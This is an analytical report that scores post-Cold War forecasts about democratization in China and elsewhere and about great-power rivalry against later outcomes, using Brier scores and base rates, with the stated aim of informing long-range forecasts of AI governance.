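# How Well Post-Cold War Geopolitical Forecasts Held Up, and What They Imply for Long-Range Forecasts of AI Governance

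## The 1990s forecasts and how to score them

A long-range forecast is a claim about events ten or more years away. In the decade after 1989, scholars, officials and intelligence agencies made many such forecasts about world politics, often looking 10 to 25 years ahead. Most of those dates have now passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened. The comparison is useful now because people are making forecasts of similar reach about AI governance (the laws, treaties, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI), and nobody can check those for years.

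The 1990s forecasts came at the end of the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that had shaped world politics since the late 1940s. Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the two Germanies united in October 1990. Mikhail Gorbachev resigned as Soviet president on 25 December 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved the next day. Few specialists had expected any of this. *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?* blames the failure more on how Western experts had studied the Soviet system than on theories of international relations.

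The surprise set off a wave of forecasting. Theorists had reputations to repair, and governments had sized their armies and alliances for an opponent that no longer existed. The political scientist Christopher Fettweis, who made an early assessment of the forecasts in *Evaluating IR's Crystal Balls* (2004), described a burst of articles that tried to identify the main features of the new international system and predict where it was heading. In *The Clash of Civilizations?*, Huntington (1993) remarked that intellectuals "have not hesitated to proliferate visions" of the new era, including the end of history, the return of rivalry between nation states and the decline of the nation state, and then offered his own. US intelligence agencies also published outlooks for 2010 and 2015, and the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a US military research institute, published *2015* (1996). According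 to the foreword of *2015*, nobody could foretell the new order "in reliable detail" but it was possible to make reasonable assumptions about its limits.

Most of this work addressed at least one of three questions. Would democracy keep spreading, above all to China and Russia? Would the great powers again arm against each other, or even go to war? And would trade and international institutions draw states into closer cooperation?

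### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

To score a forecast, a judge has to know what event would count, by what date, and how likely the forecaster thought it was. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed past long-range forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2019, found that forecasters usually left out at least one of these. A 1964 forecast said "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable." Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score if there isn't good data. A 1967 forecast said the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers later found two statistical sources to check it against, but the sources disagreed, and one of them counted from age 15.

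Probabilities are easy to omit because words seem precise enough. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, then told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took that to mean good odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), who retell the episode in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took 888,328 geopolitical forecasts that 1,832 people had given as percentages and rounded them into the coarse categories that verbal phrases imply. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Most of them looked only months ahead, so we don't know how much accuracy 20-year forecasts would lose.

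Two claims from the 1990s illustrate the test. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism (the theory that the distribution of power among states explains war and peace better than their politics or values do), recalled in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that he had expected NATO "to dwindle at the Cold War's end and ultimately to disappear". He did not specify whether it would dwindle in members, troops or purpose, when it would disappear, or how likely this was. By 2000 NATO had admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, yet Waltz judged that "in a basic sense" he had been right, because the alliance no longer had an enemy to guard against and its European members had cut their forces. A critic who counts members would reach the opposite verdict, and the forecast is too vaguely worded to settle which is right.

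In *When will the Chinese people be free?* (2007), the economist Henry Rowen revisited his 1996 forecast that China would become a democracy around 2015. In a short version of the argument from the Hoover Institution, he tied it to ratings of political rights and civil liberties published by Freedom House, an American organisation. If China kept growing rapidly, its income per person would reach $7,000 in 2015, and its freedom rating would then be "likely to be similar to Taiwan's in 1984 (thirty-three)". On the essay's scale of 0 to 100, China stood at zero when Rowen wrote. The forecast gives an event, a date and an explicit condition. Its only gaps are that "similar" is slightly vague and "likely" has no number attached.

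### The Brier score

When a forecaster does give a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If the event does not happen, the score is (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81, so one miss at that confidence adds as much to the forecaster's total as 81 hits. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

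Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q. The score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term is out of their hands, and the squared term disappears only when q equals p. Neither bluster nor hedging helps. (Published scores need some care in reading. The version in *Calibration in Context* (2026) adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, and MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, flips the sign so that higher is better.)

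Verbal forecasts can be scored roughly. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, suggest reading each standard US intelligence phrase as the midpoint of its probability range, which makes "likely" about 65%. Freedom House still rated China Not Free in 2015, so the China forecast scores 0.65² = 0.42, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score. Even a sound forecast can fail, as when someone says a shuffled deck will probably not have an ace on top and it does, so telling skill from luck takes many forecasts.

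### Calibration, resolution and the rivals to beat

An average Brier score combines two abilities, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events, so about 70% of the things a forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. Resolution is how well the probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of sorting a random list of names by sex. Someone who gives every name a 50% chance of being a woman's has good calibration but no resolution, because "John" and "Elizabeth" get the same probability even though the sex of each is nearly certain.

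The two can be pulled apart exactly, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Within each group the average score equals the squared gap between that probability and the event's actual frequency there, plus a remainder for the scatter of outcomes. Adding up the groups gives

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty,

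where uncertainty is b(1 − b), and b is the base rate, the frequency of the event across all the cases. Take a dry region where it rains on 10 days in 100, and three forecasters. One says 10% every day. A careful one picks out 20 days as riskier, of which 8 turn out wet, and says 40% for those and 2.5% for the other 80, of which 2 turn out wet. A bold one picks the same 20 days but says 90%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
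|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Careful (40% or 2.5%) | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| Bold (90% or 2.5%) | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1175 |

The bold forecaster knows as much about the weather as the careful one but scores worse than someone who knows only the yearly average. Moving the 90% forecast closer to the base rate would fix this without any new knowledge.

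So a raw score means little without a benchmark to compare it with. Forecasts that give the exact probability average 0.25 for coin tosses but about 0.07 for an ace on top of the deck, because aces are easier to predict. One benchmark is the forecaster who always quotes the historical frequency, whom MacKay calls "lazy". Another simple benchmark is a forecast that nothing will change. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a contest in forecasting deaths from armed conflict that used both kinds. One benchmark repeated each country's last observed figure, and another drew on its past 12 months.

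If an upheaval happens in one case out of ten, always forecasting "no change" with certainty gives an average Brier score of 0.10, while always forecasting a 10% chance of upheaval gives 0.09 (lower is better). Forecasting the base rate is therefore slightly more accurate, provided the forecaster has the right one. Finding it is harder in politics than in meteorology because forecasters have to decide which cases are comparable. In 1996, China could be grouped with fast-growing East Asian economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, which had both become democracies, or with the few communist party-states that had survived 1989 to 1991, none of which had become democracies.

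### What distorts a look back

Famous forecasts are not a random sample. Muehlhauser noticed that people who think long-range forecasting is possible list a few prescient examples, while people who think it hopeless list a few disasters. Critics of US intelligence cite the Soviet collapse, and defenders can cite an October 1990 estimate that Yugoslavia's federal system would cease to exist within a year. Kevin Riehle, a former intelligence analyst, singles out that estimate for its accuracy in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (2025). A hit rate can't be calculated from either case. Easy forecasts can also inflate a forecaster's hit rate, because it takes no skill to say that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years.

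Loosely worded forecasts are easy to reinterpret in hindsight, as happened with NATO's dwindling. According to Riehle, CIA analysts make a similar defence of their work on the Soviet Union. They had reported the failing economy, the unrest and the forces pulling the republics apart, and they think it unfair to be criticised for not giving a date. They have a point about the direction. But an account of decline is compatible with collapse in 1991, collapse in 2010 or a long stagnation, and it reads as a forecast of collapse in 1991 only in retrospect.

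Conditional forecasts raise a different problem, because events test them only if the stated condition comes true. If it doesn't, it is fair not to count the forecast as wrong, provided the condition can be checked, as China's growth can. But the Hoover essay also warned that the regime might crack down, that conflict with Taiwan might intervene, and that China "might just be different". The last of these would excuse any outcome, so it cannot count as a condition.

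A forecast may also come true for a reason its author did not give. If someone predicts that a state will break up after losing a war, and it
breaks up over its debts instead, the prediction was correct but the theory behind it was wrong. This matters a lot to anyone who wants to reuse the method on a new subject. A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. Riehle cites an Estonian general who told his intelligence chief that failure was inherent in the job, because if a warning leads the army to mobilise and the enemy then does not attack, the warning looks like a false alarm.

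### How intelligence agencies have scored themselves

Intelligence agencies have rarely scored their own forecasts systematically, although they had the staff, archives and motive to do so. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee tried in 1951. Its reviewers judged 36 assessments of communist intentions and found 25 correct, 3 incorrect and 8 "not yet proved incorrect". The rest of Riehle's account makes this result less impressive. The committee had missed both the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the North Korean invasion of 1950, which a tally of written judgments does not capture, and the reviewers admitted to drafting "somewhat equivocally", which left a wide margin for error.

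The US Office of National Estimates began "validity studies" of its judgments in 1955 and produced about 150 by the early 1960s. It sorted the judgments into on target, off the mark and impossible to tell, but never arrived at an overall success rate. Riehle reports that political judgments were rated less accurate than judgments about physical or quantitative matters, or were more often impossible to assess. Abbot Smith, who helped run the studies, concluded in 1969 that an objective tally was impossible, partly because it would require reviewing at least 25,000 judgments.

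Friedman and Zeckhauser think Smith gave up too soon, because a few staff members who each judged one estimate a day could keep pace with that volume. They also answer the more serious objection that every intelligence question is unique, which would make success rates meaningless. They argue that scoring is meant to show how reliable the analysts are, and that readers depend on analysts' judgment when a question is unique because there are no past results to consult.

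Their case has had limited effect. The office that oversees the US intelligence agencies grades a sample of reports each year against nine standards of good analysis but, according to Riehle, leaves out accuracy. When its graders did assess accuracy, in a 2016 review of naval intelligence, they classed 45% of the judgments as unclear. A Canadian study had more success. The analysts it covered wrongly predicted an event only 7% of the time and wrongly ruled one out 5% of the time, but only 80% of their forecasts were clear enough to judge.

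### The grading rule

Few of the 1990s forecasters gave numerical probabilities, so most of their forecasts cannot be given a Brier score. This report instead uses a coarser rule with four grades.

- *Right*: the event happened within the stated period.
- *Right direction but wrong timing*: the event came late, or by the stated date a published measure had moved substantially the forecaster's way without reaching the mark. The hope that it may yet happen earns nothing.
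- *Wrong*: the date passed with no such movement, or things went the other way.
- *Cannot be scored*: the forecaster named no definite event or no date, or a checkable condition set in advance never came true.

We grade each forecast on its original published wording rather than a later paraphrase, and only on whether the predicted event happened. We assess the forecaster's reasoning separately. Waltz's expectation about NATO cannot be scored, regardless of how sensible it looks today.

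## Predicting democracy from economic growth

In the 1990s, forecasters of democracy could draw on two patterns. The number of democracies had been rising since the mid-1970s, and nearly every rich country was already a democracy. Projecting either pattern forward is trend extrapolation, which assumes that a past rate of change or a past association will continue.

### Fukuyama and Huntington on the spread of democracy

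Francis Fukuyama's claim that history had ended, the most famous of the period, relied on these trends less than people remember. Fukuyama, then an official at the US State Department, published the essay *The End of History?* in 1989 and the book *The End of History and the Last Man* in 1992. By "history" he meant the contest between rival ideas of how to organise a society, not the course of events. Fascism had lost that contest in 1945, communism was losing it as he wrote, and he saw no other ideology with a claim to suit people everywhere better than liberal democracy. He wrote that liberalism had so far won mainly in the realm of ideas. Critics who cite the wars since 1989 against him misread his claim, because he expected wars and terrorism to continue.

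Fukuyama based only part of his argument on economic growth. He thought that modern science and industry push countries towards markets and mass education, but he doubted that they produce democracy by themselves. He pointed out that some authoritarian governments with market economies had excellent growth records. He based the rest of his argument on a human desire to be recognized as an equal, which he thought only liberal democracy could satisfy.

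Fukuyama's claim about ideologies cannot be scored because it has no date and people still disagree about whether political Islam or Chinese party rule counts as a rival with universal appeal. He also expected the liberal ideal to shape the material world "in the long run". Because he gave no date for this either, no particular fall in the number of liberal democracies would refute him, although a fall counts against him.

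Samuel Huntington's *The Third Wave* (1991) drew a more guarded conclusion from the same history. Huntington counted three waves of democratization, the latest of which began with Portugal's revolution in 1974 and had reached about 30 countries by 1990. Both earlier waves had partly reversed, with the number of democracies falling from 29 to 12 between the world wars and from 36 to 30 by the mid-1970s. He thought a third reversal was possible and listed potential causes, including a worldwide economic collapse and a return to authoritarian rule in a great power such as Russia. He also raised the possibility of an "electronic dictatorship" that would rule by manipulating information.

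He gave no date or probability, so this forecast cannot be scored either. But his method was better than assuming the upward trend would continue. Both earlier waves had ended in a reversal, and although two cases are very few, they gave a forecaster in 1991 some reason to expect a third reversal.

### How Rowen reached his dates for China

Henry Rowen's forecast for China can be scored. *The Growth of Freedoms in China* (Rowen, 2001) sets out the calculation in three steps, with enough detail to show where the forecast went wrong.

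The first step projects income. Rowen started from $1,750 per person in 1990 and assumed growth of 4.5% a year for 30 years:

1,750 × 1.045³⁰ ≈ 6,550.

He rounded this to $6,500 and converted it to about $7,500 at 1998 prices. These are international dollars, which adjust for a dollar buying more in a poor country. He deliberately chose a cautious growth rate, as China had averaged 6% over the previous 20 years.

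The second step links income to freedom. In 1998, 31 countries had incomes above $7,500, excluding those that depended on exports of oil and other raw materials. Freedom House rated 28 of them Free and the other three, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore, Partly Free.

The third step is to read off China's rating. Freedom House scores political rights and civil liberties from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), and an average of 5 is the worst that still counts as Partly Free. A 5 on both scales converts to 33 out of 100, which was Taiwan's score in 1984 and the marker Rowen had used in 1996. China had a 7 for political rights and a 6 for civil liberties, so to reach 5 on both it had to improve by two points on the first and one on the second.

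A Partly Free rating is much easier to achieve than democracy, and Singapore has held one for decades under a single ruling party. Yet the 1996 article also predicted that China would become a democracy "around 2015", and this is the prediction that Reason (2013) and many others remembered.

Besides the income figures, Rowen cited signs that China was already loosening. Villagers had directly elected over 60% of the country's nearly one million village committees by 1997. The number of lawyers had grown from about 3,000 at the start of the reforms to 110,000. In the National People's Congress, long a rubber stamp, only 64% of deputies had approved a new vice premier in 1995. He acknowledged contrary evidence, including the Communist Party committees that kept the final say over village land and the police who arrested one elected village chief and his three deputies two weeks after they won.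 He also foresaw that artificial intelligence would help the authorities analyse internet traffic, but he did not think they would necessarily prevail. His general rule was that a totalitarian regime that seriously adopts market reforms "loses control of the organs of information".

Rowen changed the date of his forecast for China twice. In 1996 he expected the country to be Partly Free by 2015. In 2001 he changed this to 2020 because a colleague had told him that his starting income of $1,950 was too high. At 4.5% growth, that correction accounts for only about two and a half years of the five-year delay. Chinese incomes then grew by over 10% a year, and in 2007 Rowen returned to Partly Free by 2015 and added Free by 2025. The *Journal of Democracy*'s summary of the article described both as "highly likely". Rowen was still optimistic when *Reason* telephoned him in 2013, and added that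 rising education would make people more willing to speak up about injustice.

### Income arrived early and freedom did not

China crossed Rowen's income threshold in 2012, eight years earlier than projected in 2001. The threshold of $7,500 in 1998 prices is about $11,790 in 2021 prices, based on the US price index in FRED's *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)* (2026), which rises from 70.1 to 110.2 between those years. China's income per person, in 2021 international dollars, was $11,405 in 2011 and $12,218 in 2012, according to the World Bank series in StatisticsTimes' *China GDP per capita* (2026). Stanford's summary attributes a higher threshold of $8,000 in 1995 prices to Rowen's original article, and China crossed that one in 2014.

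His income forecast contained two errors that partly cancelled out. The World Bank now puts China's 1990 income at $991 in that year's prices, so his corrected starting figure was still about 77% too high. But growth from 1990 to 2020 averaged about 8.5% a year, almost double his assumption. The exact year China crossed the threshold is uncertain, because comparing prices across countries is difficult and statisticians have revised the Chinese figures more than once. This doesn't change the conclusion, since China's income had reached $19,215 by 2020, more than 60% above the threshold.

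Freedom House never moved China out of the Not Free category. On Freedom House's 100-point scale, China fell from 16 for 2015 to 9 for 2020.

| Forecast made | Predicted rating | Due | Actual rating | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | At least Partly Free | 2015 | Not Free | Wrong |
| 2001 | At least Partly Free | 2020 | Not Free | Wrong |
| 2007 | Partly Free | 2015 | Not Free | Wrong |
| 2007 | Free | 2025 | Not Free | Wrong |

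The growth that Rowen's forecast assumed did occur, so the failure lies in the link between income and freedom. In 2001, he listed three objections to the forecast. The first was that no strong theory explained the link, and he answered that the pattern was strong anyway. The second was that growth might disappoint, and he guessed that political turmoil would be the cause if it did. The third, which turned out to be the one that mattered, was that the link might be weaker in China than elsewhere. He replied that people could have said the same, wrongly, about many new democracies.

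The signs of loosening also proved unreliable. In 2018 the National People's Congress, whose dissenting votes Rowen had tabulated, voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the limit on presidential terms. China also passed the target of 300,000 lawyers that its president had set in 1992, but the courts remained under party control.

His confidence rose between 1996 and 2007. The Hoover Institution version of the 1996 forecast used only the word "likely", which gives a Brier score of 0.42. The two 2007 forecasts used "highly likely". If that means 80% to 95%, the range US intelligence agencies use for "very likely", each has a Brier score of about 0.77.

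In 2007, James Mann, a former Beijing correspondent, doubted that growth would make China democratic. He argued in *The three futures of China*, in the Los Angeles Times, that Americans heard a great deal about a China that would liberalise or collapse, and very little about one that would stay as it was. US presidents of both parties had promised that trade would liberalise China, but Mann thought no change was perhaps the most likely outcome. His reasons were that the urban middle class, which was supposed to demand democracy, had more to lose from change than anyone outside the party, and that nobody had explained when or why the party's leaders would give up power. He asked what the political system would look like in "say, 25 years", or by 2032. His forecast has held for the first 19 of those years, though it was simply a forecast of no change.

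### What 31 countries can and cannot show

Thirty-one cases without an exception are still compatible with an exception rate of about one in eleven. If a share p of all countries that ever pass the threshold will be exceptions, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no exceptions among 31 is (1 − p)³¹. Setting this equal to 5%, the usual cut-off, gives p ≈ 9%.

Even with a 9% exception rate, Rowen's forecast would have been likely to come true. A bigger problem is that the 31 countries were not independent cases. Many of the rich countries of 1998 were neighbours in western Europe, former British settler colonies or military allies of the United States, and they had often become democratic together or under the same pressure. If the 31 countries provided only as much information as ten independent ones, the same calculation allows an exception rate of up to 26%. Rowen partly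 anticipated this problem and repeated his analysis without countries that Britain had ruled or northern Europeans had settled. The correlation was weaker but still statistically significant.

Leaving out the oil states also removed known exceptions. Excluding them is defensible because a government that lives off oil has less need to tax its citizens and bargain with them. But these states show that wealth can coexist with dictatorship when rulers have another way to stay in power, so a forecaster has to consider whether a disciplined party with a large security service might also keep rulers in power.

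A snapshot of 1998 also can't show how long a country stays unfree after crossing the threshold, because many of the 31 had been democracies long before they were that rich. The pattern also depends on the year. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated Czechoslovakia's income in the late 1980s at well above Rowen's threshold, and Freedom House rated the country Not Free, so a 1988 survey would have included a communist exception. That exception had gone by 1998, more because of Soviet policy than Czechoslovak income. Rowen's updated version of the rule, quoted in China Digital Times, used 2005 data, and Singapore was the only country above $8,000 not rated Free. The pattern was even neater by then, but no more informative about what a rich one-party state would do next.

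### Does wealth create democracies or keep them alive?

Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), pointed out that two different processes could explain why rich countries tend to be democratic. Growth might cause dictatorships to become democracies. Or dictatorships might fall for many reasons, at any level of income, and the resulting democracies might survive only where people are well off. Using data on 135 countries from 1950 to 1990, they found strong evidence that wealth helps democracies survive, but little that growth ends dictatorships.

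The distinction matters a great deal for Rowen because one of the works he cited is about survival. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), by Przeworski, Limongi and two colleagues, estimated the expected life of a democracy at each level of income. The first two columns below show these estimates, with income in 1985 dollars. The yearly chance of collapse is one divided by the expected life. Only the last column depends on an invented assumption, which is that every dictatorship, rich or poor, has the same 2% chance each year of becoming a democracy.

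| Income per person | Expected life of a democracy | Yearly chance of collapse | Eventual share of democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 8.5 years | 12% | 15% |
| $1,000–2,000 | 16 years | 6% | 24% |
| $2,000–4,000 | 33 years | 3% | 40% |
| $4,000–6,000 | 100 years | 1% | 67% |
| Over $6,000 | No end observed | 0% | 100% |

The last column gives the long-run share of democracies, s, at which as many countries enter democracy as leave it each year. If a is the yearly chance of entering and d the yearly chance of leaving, then a(1 − s) = ds, so s = a/(a + d). The result is a steep relationship between wealth and democracy, even though wealth causes no transitions in this example.

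If rich dictatorships had a 2% chance of ending each year, half would still be in place after 34 years. A forecaster who applied that rate to China in 1996 would have given it about a 32% chance of a transition to democracy by 2015 and earned a Brier score of 0.10, much better than Rowen's 0.42. The 2% is only an illustration, but a forecaster would get a figure of roughly that size from the base rate at which dictatorships end, whereas Rowen looked at how many rich countries are free.

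Carles Boix and Susan Stokes disputed Przeworski and Limongi's conclusion in 2003. They argued that growth does make transitions more likely, and that the effect is clearer in data reaching back before 1950, when today's rich democracies were making their transitions. In 2008, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues found that the relationship between income and democracy largely disappeared when they tracked each country over time instead of comparing rich countries with poor ones. Even if Boix and Stokes are right, Rowen's forecast is still weak, because knowing that growth makes a transition more likely does not tell a forecaster when it will happen.

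When Chin (2017) replicated Rowen's model in *The Longest March*, it predicted no democracy in China before 2030 to 2035, later than Rowen had forecast. According to the Daily Times' *Is democracy in China's future*, Chin updated the model with data from 140 countries at five-year intervals between 1950 and 2015, and accounted for a country's past experience of democracy as well as its income. China had grown faster than Rowen assumed, so the later date must come from how the model connects income and the other variables to democracy, not from slower growth. Chin also thought the regime had popular legitimacy and saw no major social group pressing for democracy.

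Other forecasts for China are still unresolved. Gilley (2019), in *The Young and The Restless*, defended an expectation from 2004 that a transition would come around 2020 and no later than 2030. Gilley's latest date is the start of Chin's earliest range, so at least one of the two forecasts will look badly wrong within a few years.

### The world record since 1990

The global trend matched optimists' expectations for more than a decade, but some people who worked on democracy abroad had doubts well before it turned. In *The End of the Transition Paradigm* (2002), Thomas Carothers attacked the assumption that any country leaving dictatorship is moving toward democracy. Of nearly 100 countries that policymakers called transitional, he thought fewer than 20 were clearly becoming well-functioning democracies. Most had settled into a grey zone, some with real elections but ineffective governments,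 others with one dominant group that had blurred the line between itself and the state. He also objected to the idea that elections alone would bring deeper reform. Rowen's hope that village elections would prepare people for higher-level elections rests on much the same idea.

The fullest data on what followed come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that draws on ratings by more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 87 democracies at the end of 2025, down from a peak of 95 in 2016, and 92 autocracies, where 74% of the world's people lived. The number of liberal democracies, which have strong courts and legislatures as well as free elections, had fallen from a peak of 45 in 2009 to 31. Autocratization, a sustained decline in a country's democratic institutions, was under way in 44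 countries, up from 12 in 2005.

The size of the decline depends on whether democracy is averaged across countries or people. On V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, the country average has fallen 10% since 2012, to its 1995 level. When countries are weighted by population, the average has fallen 30% since 2003, to its 1978 level. Nord and colleagues prefer the weighted average because democracy is rule by the people, and gains in the Seychelles do not make up for losses in India. But forecasters in the 1990s mostly talked about countries, and by that measure the world has lost much less of what it had gained since 1975, when there were only 36 democracies.

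The counts are also uncertain. Nord and colleagues classify 21 countries as too close to the boundary between democracy and autocracy to place with confidence, so the true number of democracies in 2025 could be anywhere from 74 to 95, and 95 would match the 2016 peak. The share of people living in autocracies depends even more on how India is classified. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022, since updated with 2025 figures) notes that India is an autocracy in V-Dem's data but still a democracy in another dataset, the Lexical Index. Counting India, with its 1.4 billion people, as a democracy would cut the share from 74% to about 57%. The direction of change is more certain than its size, since every approach that Our World in Data compared recorded some democratic decline in India and most found one worldwide.

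The decline also casts doubt on the part of the income argument that had held up best, that democracies survive above a certain income. At the end of 2025 V-Dem classed Hungary and Türkiye as electoral autocracies, countries that hold multiparty elections without the freedoms that make them fair. Both had been democracies, and both are far richer than the level above which Przeworski and colleagues had never seen a democracy die. They might still count as surviving democracies under a stricter definition of collapse, which asks only whether a government can still lose an election. Either way, the finding was another pattern that had no exceptions in a limited sample.

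Huntington's guarded view held up better than a straight projection. V-Dem dates the start of the current wave of autocratization to about 2000, less than ten years after his book, and Russia was one of the countries that became more autocratic.

### The dispute over whether democracy has declined

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether democracy has declined globally. Much of the evidence comes from experts' ratings, which could fall without any real change if years of articles about dying democracies have made the experts stricter or gloomier. Little and Meng therefore used measures that require less judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, how large their winning margins are, and whether leaders evade term limits. These measures showed little or no global deterioration over the previous decade, though Little and Meng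 did not deny that democracy had declined in particular countries.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues replied for V-Dem in the same journal, arguing that measures based on countable facts have biases too. A leader can take over the television stations and intimidate judges without touching the election rules, and a measure based on election results will show the change late or not at all. They also tested whether V-Dem's experts had grown more pessimistic and found little evidence that they had.

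The reply is persuasive about what the countable facts leave out, and V-Dem's own figures are consistent with it. Between 2015 and 2025, freedom of expression worsened in 44 countries and improved in 11, while the quality of elections worsened in 22 and improved in 7. The decline is greatest in the areas that Little and Meng's indicators cover least. But experts also have to use the most judgment in these areas, so we would expect the same pattern if their standards had shifted. Tests of the experts can provide evidence against such a shift but can't rule it out.

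Little and Meng's indicators are roughly flat while V-Dem's ratings fall, but this disagreement matters less than it might for scoring the 1990s forecasts. A forecast that democracy would keep rising through to the 2020s as it had from 1974 to 1990 would be wrong on both measures.

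## Predicting great-power conflict from the balance of power

Structural realists thought that power mattered more than who governed. They could therefore begin a forecast of rivalry and war by counting the great powers, and could mostly ignore whether China or Russia would become democratic.

### From a count of powers to a forecast

The theory starts from anarchy, meaning that there is no authority above states to protect them. Each state has to look after its own security, and because it can't be sure what its neighbours intend, it watches their strength relative to its own. In *Back to the Future*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer (1990) counted a state as a "pole" if it had a reasonable prospect of defending itself on its own against the strongest state.

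The number of poles suggests how states will behave. If there is only one, other states should try to balance against it by arming or forming alliances. If there are two, each has to match the other by building up its own forces, because no ally is strong enough to make up the difference. With three or more, alliances matter more and are less reliable. A threatened state may leave the fighting to others or misjudge who will join in, and an aggressor may strike before a coalition forms against it.

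Part of the argument is that more great powers make more pairs that could go to war. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n powers, so two powers make one pair, and the five that Mearsheimer expected in Europe once the superpowers had withdrawn (Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy) make ten. But ten pairs are ten times as dangerous as one only if each is equally likely to fight. Six of these pairs consisted of countries that already belonged to the same alliance and to the European Community, and a forecaster who thought war among them nearly impossible would have counted only four dangerous pairs.

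Mearsheimer admitted that his case rested "chiefly on deduction". Europe had always had several great powers until 1945, so he had only one bipolar period to compare with the rest of its history. That period was far more peaceful. Its two small wars probably killed no more than 15,000 people, while the two world wars killed some 50 million. But it was also the only period with nuclear weapons, which he believed had helped keep the peace, so the comparison can't show how much the number of powers contributed. In the Carnegie Council's *The World Ahead* (2011), the political scientist Richard Betts added that the two-power contests between Athens and Sparta and between Rome and Carthage ended badly.

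Realists could not even agree on the count. Waltz published his main forecast in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), which later appeared in Turkish as *Uluslararası Politikanın Değişen Yapısı* (2008). He thought the world was still bipolar in an altered form, because Russia could still take care of itself. Christopher Layne, a fellow realist writing in the same year, saw one great power, and by 2000 so did Waltz. (Waltz also recalled forecasting in 1964 that bipolarity would last until the end of the century. If it ended with the Soviet Union, he was nine years out on a 36-year forecast, which is better than most of what follows.)

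### Mearsheimer's Europe without the superpowers

Mearsheimer's main forecast in *Back to the Future* was conditional, though many people remember the paper as a prediction that Europe would return to its violent past. He examined a scenario in which Soviet forces left Eastern Europe, American and British forces left the Continent, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact stopped working as alliances, even if they survived on paper. In that case, he thought, the next decades would probably be less violent than 1900 to 1945 but substantially more prone to violence than 1945 to 1990.

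Several other forecasts depended on the same scenario. Mearsheimer thought the most likely result was that more European countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Germany would want them to deter a Soviet attack and resist blackmail, and the small states of Eastern Europe would want them for similar reasons. He recommended letting Germany build a secure arsenal and trying to stop the spread there. He also thought Hungary and Romania might go to war over the Hungarian minority in Transylvania.

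Only the Soviet half of the condition was met. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and the last Russian troops left Germany in 1994, but the United States still had 100,000 troops in Western Europe when Waltz wrote in 2000. Germany did not build nuclear weapons. Hungary and Romania signed a treaty in 1996 and later became NATO allies. Since the full condition was not met, these forecasts cannot be scored.

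Critics disagree about how well Mearsheimer's theory has held up. Kissane's *Offensive Realism and Central & Eastern Europe after the Cold War* compares four of his predictions with the peace that followed and concludes that something was wrong. *Huntington vs. Mearsheimer vs. Fukuyama* (E-International Relations, 2018) considers the theory still largely untested because American power remains central to Europe's security. The historian Francis Gavin's *Learning from the big, bold 1990s debates over the post-Cold War world* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2021) counts the expected American departure from Europe as a failed prediction in itself.

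Gavin has a point, because Mearsheimer predicted an American withdrawal as well as assuming it. He wrote that without the Soviet threat the United States was "likely to abandon the Continent", and that Germany would probably reject NATO as it then existed. If "the next decades" means at least two, both forecasts were wrong. He also called it "quite likely" that both superpowers would cut their forces but keep some in place. That did not happen either, since the Soviet forces left completely and the American forces only in part.

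Europe did become more violent after the Cold War. The wars in the former Yugoslavia killed more than 100,000 people, several times Mearsheimer's total for 1945 to 1990, so Kissane's description of a continent-wide peace is hard to accept. But those wars grew out of the collapse of a federal state, whereas Mearsheimer's argument centred on competition among five major powers. He mentioned that the Soviet Union might break up, but did not examine what would follow. He thought Germany and the Soviet Union would most likely end up about equally strong, but the Soviet Union dissolved about 18 months later.

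### How long would the United States stay on top?

In his 1993 article, Waltz wrote that China, Japan, and either Germany or a unified West European state might become great powers within ten or twenty years. He judged great-power status by a combination of population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, political stability and competence. China met this test by 2013, when it had the world's second-largest economy and military budget. Germany and Japan did not, and the European Union never became a state.

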